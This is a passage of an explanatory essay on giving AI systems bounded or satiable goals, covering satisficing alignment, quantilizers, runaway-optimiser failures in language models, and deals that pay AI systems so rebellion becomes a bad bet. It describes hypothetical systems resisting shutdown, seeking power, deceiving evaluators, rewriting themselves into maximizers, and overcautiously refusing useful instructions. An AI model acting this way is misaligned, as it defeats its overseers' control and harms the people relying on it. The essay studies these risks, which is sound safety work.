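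Modest wants don't always result from deprivation, though. The small-scale societies that Galbraith and colleagues studied reported high satisfaction on very low incomes, and dismissing that as mere adaptation would be presumptuous. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational, and would distinguish good ones from bad by how the person who holds them appraises them. A system could apply this test by telling people about alternatives and asking whether they still endorse what they want, but the way it describes the alternatives will influence their answers.

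Kanwal and Tran argue that such influence is unavoidable, so designers should govern it. They note that schools deliberately teach children to value fairness and that public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. They think people should be able to endorse changes in their preferences on reflection, and that these changes should rest on accurate beliefs and be free of manipulation. By this standard, a system could tell the woman in the village what a doctor can do for her, but it could not persuade her that 60 units are plenty just because it has only 60.

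### Combining satiable and unlimited wants

A system that serves many people also has to weigh some people's limited wants against others' unlimited ones. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, it has to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the main assumptions are that each person's preferences and the system's obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but equal weights mean little without a common unit for different people's utility.

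Suppose ten people share 10,000 units of resources. For nine of them, each unit is worth 1 point up to 100 units, and further units are worth nothing. The tenth values every unit equally. If each unit is worth 0.99 points to him, total points are highest when the nine get 100 units each and he gets 9,100. If each is worth 1.01 points, the total is highest when he gets all 10,000. He gets at least 91% of the resources either way, but whether the other nine get anything depends on how the value of a unit to him compares with its value to them, which their choices don't reveal.

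The usual way of training chatbots avoids this problem because it ignores how strongly each person feels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that fitting one reward model to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking. This keeps the man with unlimited wants from having more influence than anyone else, but it also gives no extra weight to someone in desperate need.

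Bargaining can do better. A standard rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. If all ten would otherwise get nothing, the nine get 100 units each, which fully satisfies them and uses 9% of the resources, and the tenth gets the other 9,100. Valuing the tenth person's units a thousand times as highly would multiply every possible product by a thousand, so the choice would stay the same. If most people's wants are as limited as their answers to the lottery survey suggest, a rich society could satisfy them with a small share of its resources.

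Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers one such bargain, in which people with common-sense values would turn the Milky Way into a utopia and total utilitarians would use all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

The outlook is much worse when several groups have linear values. They can still gain if the same resources serve more than one group, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create beings that have plenty of both. But two groups that each want as much worship as possible for a different god have little to offer each other, because any resources that go to one are unavailable to the other.

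The bargain also depends on what happens without a deal. If the tenth person already controls all 10,000 units, he has nothing to gain by sharing them. If a majority vote decides, most people might ban something they barely care about but a minority values enormously. Someone might also make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If she carries out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade, according to views that give great weight to suffering.

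Timing matters because one person can have both satiable and insatiable wants. Suppose a man gets 1 point of utility from each unit he spends on comfort, up to 100 units, and 0.01 points from each unit he spends on monuments to himself, without limit. With 100 units, he spends everything on comfort, and a system observing him detects only a satiable want. With a million, he spends 999,900 on monuments, which provide 99% of his total utility. A bargain that satisfies him today might fall far short of what he wants once he is rich.

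Some economists and philosophers hope that people who have met their own needs will spend the rest of their resources on helping others. Forethought doubts that they will do so reliably. It estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. The resources left over after a bargain might therefore go to monuments rather than to helping others.

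### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties arise because designers have chosen the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters to them. Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

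Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people the system affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant admits that it doesn't know how a person's preferences extend to new situations. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also lets the person's values develop without manipulation, and refuses to harm others on the person's behalf.

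People can set a standard for how much is enough without measuring a utility curve. If the AI agent at the Stockholm café had followed a rule to keep a month's supply in stock, it would have had no reason to order 6,000 napkins, regardless of the owners' preferences about napkins. This is an advantage in familiar roles, where people already know roughly what a competent worker does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not agreed on a standard, a system could follow the one they would have agreed on. In unfamiliar situations, this brings back the earlier problem, because the system has to predict people's judgments about cases they have never faced. Negotiation also takes work, and Li warns that relying on it could favour communities that already have good institutions for making decisions together.

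### Thresholds for language models

Developers can build the idea of "enough" into a system by maximizing one criterion and requiring the others only to reach a threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for language models with a method called SITAlign, which its authors describe as satisficing alignment. In simplified form, it looks for answers that

maximize average helpfulness, subject to average harmlessness ≥ a threshold.

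Suppose a model could give three answers. The first scores 9 for helpfulness and −20 for harmlessness, the second 7 and −11, and the third 3 and −2. A system that adds the two scores picks the third answer, because its total is 1 and the others are negative. A system that picks the most helpful answer with a harmlessness score of at least −12 rejects the first and picks the second. Harmlessness beyond that threshold does not affect the choice, as under a capped utility function.

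SITAlign works while the model is writing, without retraining it. For each of ten candidates for the next word or part of a word, it estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be. It then gives harmlessness just enough weight for the answer to meet the threshold, or no weight if the answer would meet it anyway.

To check whether a threshold made sense, the researchers had a small model write 20 answers to each test question. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers used −12 as the threshold.

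They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the two scores. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers were at least as helpful as those of an unmodified model, and SITAlign's rate was 22.3% higher. When the second criterion was humour instead of harmlessness, the advantage was about 10%. The weighted method did better on harmlessness and humour, as one would expect, since SITAlign stops optimizing for them once they reach the threshold. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, while harmlessness improved slightly and eventually levelled off.

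The experiments show that a threshold can save effort for other goals, but they don't show that −12 is safe enough. Up to a tenth of the answers above it may still be harmful, which might be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for instructions that could kill someone. The threshold also applies to an average, so some answers can fall below it. The researchers used models that are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 instead of human judges.

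SITAlign also puts no limit on helpfulness, the criterion it maximizes, so it can still overoptimize a flawed helpfulness score. The researchers leave open whether satisficing would reduce this problem.

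## Would a bounded objective make an AI system stop?

SITAlign's threshold is an example of satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. Simon thought people rarely have the time or knowledge to find the best option, so they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. In one of his examples, a homeowner sets a price and sells to the first buyer who offers it.

Suppose an owner gets one offer a week, spread evenly between $200,000 and $300,000. If she accepts anything above $280,000, she waits five weeks on average and gets about $290,000. If she holds out for at least $299,000, she waits about 100 weeks and gets only $9,500 more. But a maximizer who took the wait into account would also sell early, so the example doesn't show that a good enough option is ever preferable to the best one.

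In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that it can be reasonable to turn down something better even when accepting it would require no sacrifice. Someone who has had a good lunch might turn down a snack from the fridge beside her desk, even though she would enjoy it, because she is fine as she is. Slote thought the same about morality. A hotel manager who gives a stranded family a decent free room has acted well, even if he didn't look for the best one.

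Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that such a theory lets people make things worse for no reason. If ten people are about to be rescued and saving eight counts as good enough, the theory seems to permit someone to go out of his way to stop two of the rescues. Slote's defenders can add a rule against doing harm, but then much of the theory's moral guidance would come from that rule.

Satisficing may be good for people. The Psychologist reports that job seekers who looked for the best job felt worse than those who settled for a good one. The researchers suggest that considering many possibilities raises expectations and leaves more room for regret. These findings are not a reason to build machines that satisfice. The appeal of a satisficing machine is that it might stop, but Bradley warns that it may be indifferent to what it does above its threshold.

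### Paying for certainty

A system with a capped goal may not stop at the cap. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never completely rule out a miscount or a faulty sensor, so if it maximizes expected utility, it will keep working to raise the probability that it has succeeded.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the system is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. Each check finds and fixes nine tenths of the remaining possible errors, but uses ten times as many resources as the previous check.

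| Check | Cost | Remaining chance of failure | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | $100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | $1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.000009 |
| 9 | $1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.000000000009 |

The first three checks raise the system's confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999%. Since its objective doesn't include money, the system still has reason to make a ninth and a tenth check, so capping how much it can gain doesn't limit how much it will spend.

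An obvious remedy is to penalize spending. If each dollar counts as one ten-millionth of a success, the second check is worthwhile because it costs $100, or 0.00001 of a success, and gains 0.00009. The third costs $1,000, or 0.0001, and gains only 0.000009, so the system stops after spending $110. But this works only for effects that the designers thought to penalize, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed what can happen to the others. The system also can't be sure of finishing while people might switch it off. Unless the objective gives their control some value, the system has a reason to get them out of the way, even if its goal is only a modest number of paperclips.

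### Stopping when the average is good enough

Designers could instead program the system to stop once its expected result reaches a target. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. It can stop once it calculates a 90% chance that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it doesn't need to count them again.

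Armstrong worries that a satisficer could easily reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A maximizer's expected result is at least as high as a satisficer's, so if the satisficer can reach the target, the maximizer can too. For a system that can modify itself, the rewrite may be simpler than working out a plan.

A reader replied with a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her average at the start is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, who would wait for the ten and average exactly 9.

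Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing her whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it, but she would then behave like a maximizer. In easier cases, a satisficer that can already reach its target has no need to change. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a satisficer often has no reason *not* to become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than his title makes. The problem is still serious, because the system might also build a separate maximizer to do the job and leave it running afterwards.

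Another reader pointed out that it matters whether the limit applies to the average or to each outcome. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. A system that maximizes the average of min(paperclips, 9) would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips, but it would then keep using resources to become more certain that it had made them. Armstrong also considered requiring the satisficer never to let its expected result fall below the target. He concluded that it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that it could never receive evidence that lowered the expected result.

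### Drawing from ordinary actions

Because a threshold leaves many extreme plans acceptable, some researchers have changed how the system chooses a plan. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from the plans that ordinary traders use, rank them by expected profit, and pick one at random from the top fraction q.

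Let p(a) be the probability that an ordinary trader chooses plan a. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides by q to make their probabilities add up to 1:

Q(a) = p(a)/q for plans in the top fraction, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest.

No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it is for an ordinary trader. If plan a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, then

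average of c under Q ≤ (1/q) × average of c under p.

The designers don't need to know what the harm would be. If one ordinary plan in a million would crash the market and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 choices on average. A maximizer would cause one every time if crashing the market were the most profitable plan.

The guarantee weakens as the system makes more choices. Over 10,000 independent choices, ordinary traders would have about a 1% chance of causing a crash, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63%. The guarantee is weaker still if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 10% and ten steps, a disastrous sequence can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be for a person, even though every step looks ordinary.

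The guarantee also conflicts directly with usefulness. If only one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, the system is unlikely to find it unless q is around one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. The approach also assumes that ordinary actions are fairly safe, which may not be true for a machine that acts faster and more widely than a person. Nobody has settled how to build a quantilizer, and a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter calls training them an open problem.

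### Aiming at a target

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues work on agents that have no utility function to maximize. Instead, the designer gives the agent an aspiration, such as a stock of 1,000 napkins on average, and the agent looks for a way to hit it. If the supplier sells only boxes of 800 and 1,300, the agent can order the small box with probability 0.6 and the large one with probability 0.4, because

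0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 1,300 = 1,000.

In a longer task, it gives each later step its own target so that the overall average stays the same.

This agent has no reason to seek more certainty or more napkins once its plan averages 1,000 napkins. But a 1% chance of 100,000 napkins, with none otherwise, also averages 1,000. The agent therefore needs a second rule for choosing among plans that hit the target. Choosing at random could be dangerous. In 2021 Alex Turner argued that satisficers that choose at random tend to seek power, because keeping their options open usually leads to a larger number of acceptable outcomes. For example, if a robot can end up switched off in one way and running in 99, for most goals it is more likely to stay on.

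Heitzig and colleagues favour explicit safety criteria for choosing among plans, such as predictable results or small effects on the surroundings. That seems better than leaving the choice to chance, and it uses freedom that a maximizer doesn't have. But much of the system's safety then depends on those criteria, which designers can get wrong as they can any other objective.

Homeostatic agents have several targets. Suppose an agent's discomfort is the sum of the squared distances of its food and water levels from their targets. If food is 1 unit below its target and water is 10 units below, a unit of food reduces discomfort by 1 and a unit of water by 100 − 81 = 19. The agent therefore attends to whichever level is furthest from its target, and going past either target increases its discomfort.

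In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), simulated agents had to meet several competing needs while moving around a landscape. An agent that stayed in a spot rich in one resource would meet its need for that resource but not its other needs. Agents with a separate learning module for each need did better than agents with one module for all of them.

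Keeping its own needs in balance does not make an agent helpful. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) simulated pairs of agents. An agent whose energy fell too low could not move and had to rely on its partner for food. Agents learned to help only when their partner's distress also lowered their own internal state, not when they could merely observe it. Homeostatic agents can also face the certainty problem. An agent that expects shortages may hoard supplies or try to control its surroundings to keep its levels safe.

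### Language models with bounded tasks

The BioBlue experiments tested whether language models can keep to such limits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each. In these experiments, GPT-4o mini overshot its target by almost 11,000. They gave a verdict for each model but published no failure rates.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
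|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| Keep one level near its target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Balance two totals with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint, mostly succeeded with one |

The harvest task had no runaway growth. GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested too little, often repeating the same cycle of amounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the regrowth.

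When the models had two levels to manage, their failures varied in size. In one run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps before it began to overfill the second level, which ended 227 units above its target. In the balancing task, the models received an explicit hint that balancing the two totals was beneficial. In one run, GPT-4o mini still put all ten units into the second total from step 6 onward, and finished with totals of 125 and 1,105.

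Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, say that models usually don't recover once they flip into this behaviour. They didn't average the results because runs fail at different steps and on different objectives, so an average would hide the pattern. That is a good reason, but a count of how many of the ten runs failed would still have been useful.

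Penalizing excess in the task with two levels did not keep these models within bounds. Pihlakas and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that developers often train models on a weighted sum of several rewards, and pursuing only one objective can then score as well as balancing them all. They suggest training with diminishing returns on each reward, but have not tested whether that helps. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiments, so they show that models can fail this way, but not how common the failure is in current models.

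### Satisfying an AI system's own preferences

Training can also give a system preferences that its developers didn't intend, and some of these may be possible to satisfy fully. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying such preferences when doing so takes few resources. For example, if a system wants a high score from whatever program grades its work, developers can give it one. The essay compares these preferences to hunger, which is harmless in people who can afford food but drives many to steal if they have no other way to eat.

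Developers would look for a payment that the system values as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. They would provide it for as long as they did not catch the system undermining their control. If the best outcome is worth 1 to the system and getting caught is worth 0, the payment is worth 0.99. If the system is 90% sure that developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The system would then rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above about 89%.

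A bounded objective might also benefit research. A system that no longer needs to keep raising its score may put more effort into work that is hard for people to check, such as AI safety research, instead of making poor work look good.

But Redwood Research acknowledges several limits to this method. A system's preferences can be hard to identify. In the essay's trial of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. A system may also have ambitious goals alongside easily satisfied ones. If 90% of its unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first part may leave the desire for power to drive its behavior. And the method is not a lasting solution, because a system vastly more powerful than people could be almost certain that a bid for power would succeed.

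Satisfied systems may also work less hard. The prospect of a reward may keep a system working after its code has failed the tests ten times. More training might restore the effort, but it might also cause something like hedonic adaptation, so that the same reward no longer satisfies the system.

### Making rebellion a bad bet

A related proposal does not require the system's preferences to be satiable. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be averse to risk over resources, such as money and computing power. If such a system turned out to have the wrong goals, it would prefer a likely small payment to a less likely conquest of the world. The suggested utility function for w dollars is

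u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which rises toward a ceiling of 1. If the system has an even chance of taking over the universe, and failure would leave it with nothing, rebelling is worth almost exactly 0.5. A promised payment of x dollars, which the system expects to receive with probability t, is worth t × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). When t is 0.51, this exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. A system with linear utility would demand most of the universe.

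| Chance that people pay as promised | Payment needed with the suggested function | Payment needed with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 60% | $179 | 83% of the universe |
| 51% | $393 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% or less | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

Spread over time, $394 comes to a wage of about ten cents a day. Forethought would pay far more, partly to allow for errors and partly because AI systems may deserve it. The system also wouldn't become more willing to take risks as it got richer. If it already has w dollars, e^(−0.01(w + x)) equals e^(−0.01w) × e^(−0.01x), so its existing wealth multiplies every option's distance from the ceiling by the same factor and doesn't change which option it chooses.

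The system could still be affordable if it were much less averse to risk. Lowering the value from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the payment to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for very capable work. But a system that is too averse to risk would rather steal $10 with near certainty than work for a larger but less certain wage.

As the last row of the table shows, the scheme fails when the system thinks it is more likely to succeed in taking over than people are to keep their promises. This is the certainty problem again, because a system close to its ceiling cares almost entirely about how likely a payoff is, and so prefers a 99.9% chance of taking over to a 99% chance of any payment. Forethought therefore sees these deals as a way to get earlier systems to help make later, more powerful ones safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the deals would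 deprive people of the warning that a failed rebellion provides. The reply was that a system that was paid to reveal its real goals would provide a similar warning without the damage.

The function also has no lower bound. At a wealth of −$1,000, utility is about −22,000, so the system would go to great lengths to avoid catastrophes. Forethought warns that a system that cared only about human welfare might refuse useful instructions because of a tiny added risk, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. It advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

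Developers also have to train the system to be risk-averse, and they can do so only with gambles far smaller than a takeover. There is some evidence that the risk aversion carries over. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to be risk-averse, and they remained so in settings unlike those in training. The study leaves open whether these preferences are coherent enough for people to buy a system's cooperation.

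Some models are already cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much less than a gamble's average value a model would accept as a sure sum. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this discount grew from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million, while two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The proposal needs far more caution than this. For a coin flip between $10 million and nothing, a model with a 15% discount would accept a sure $4.25 million, while a model with even the milder of Forethought's two functions would accept about $693,000.

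### What limits cost

The most direct drawback of limiting a system's goal is that the system leaves some good undone. For example, a vaccination system might stop at a set number of people although more could benefit. If the limit instead applied to the money and computing power the system may use, or the risk it may take, it could still protect as many people as those limits allowed.

It is less clear whether limits reduce effort. Forethought argues that diminishing utility need not make a system lazy, because a utility function describes how an agent chooses between gambles, not how hard it works. People slow down as they get richer partly because they dislike effort, and training might prevent this in machines. An employer can also arrange bonuses so that a cautious worker takes risks with the firm's money, as hedge funds do with their traders. Redwood Research expects some loss of effort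 by default but thinks developers can measure it before deployment.

A cautious model can still surprise the person using it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* describes a hypothetical risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before giving it the whole portfolio. If the model became more cautious as the stakes rose, it would pass the test and then turn down gambles that the manager wanted it to take.

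Competition may be the hardest problem to avoid, because a developer that limits its own system doesn't limit anyone else's. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and the limited system's resources grow by 5% a year while the unlimited system's grow by 10%. After 50 years, the limited system has about 9% of the total. This matters less where customers decide which systems survive, since few of them want a system that wastes their money, and more where systems can gather resources and use them to make more systems.

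*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models that last case, in which AI systems design their own successors. A system's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants reproduces. If a system makes three copies and each descendant makes only one, it has three descendants in the tenth generation. If it makes two copies and each descendant also makes two, it has 1,024. Selection therefore favours systems that are good at designing successful successors, regardless of how well their first generation does.

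The model predicts that if a system's reproduction depends partly on real usefulness and partly on deceiving the people who judge it, both usefulness and deception will evolve. The paper tentatively suggests capping reproductive success and basing that success on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. The cap would limit how much a system can gain by outdoing its rivals, whatever its own objective. But it would have to apply to every developer, because a single exempt system could outgrow the rest.
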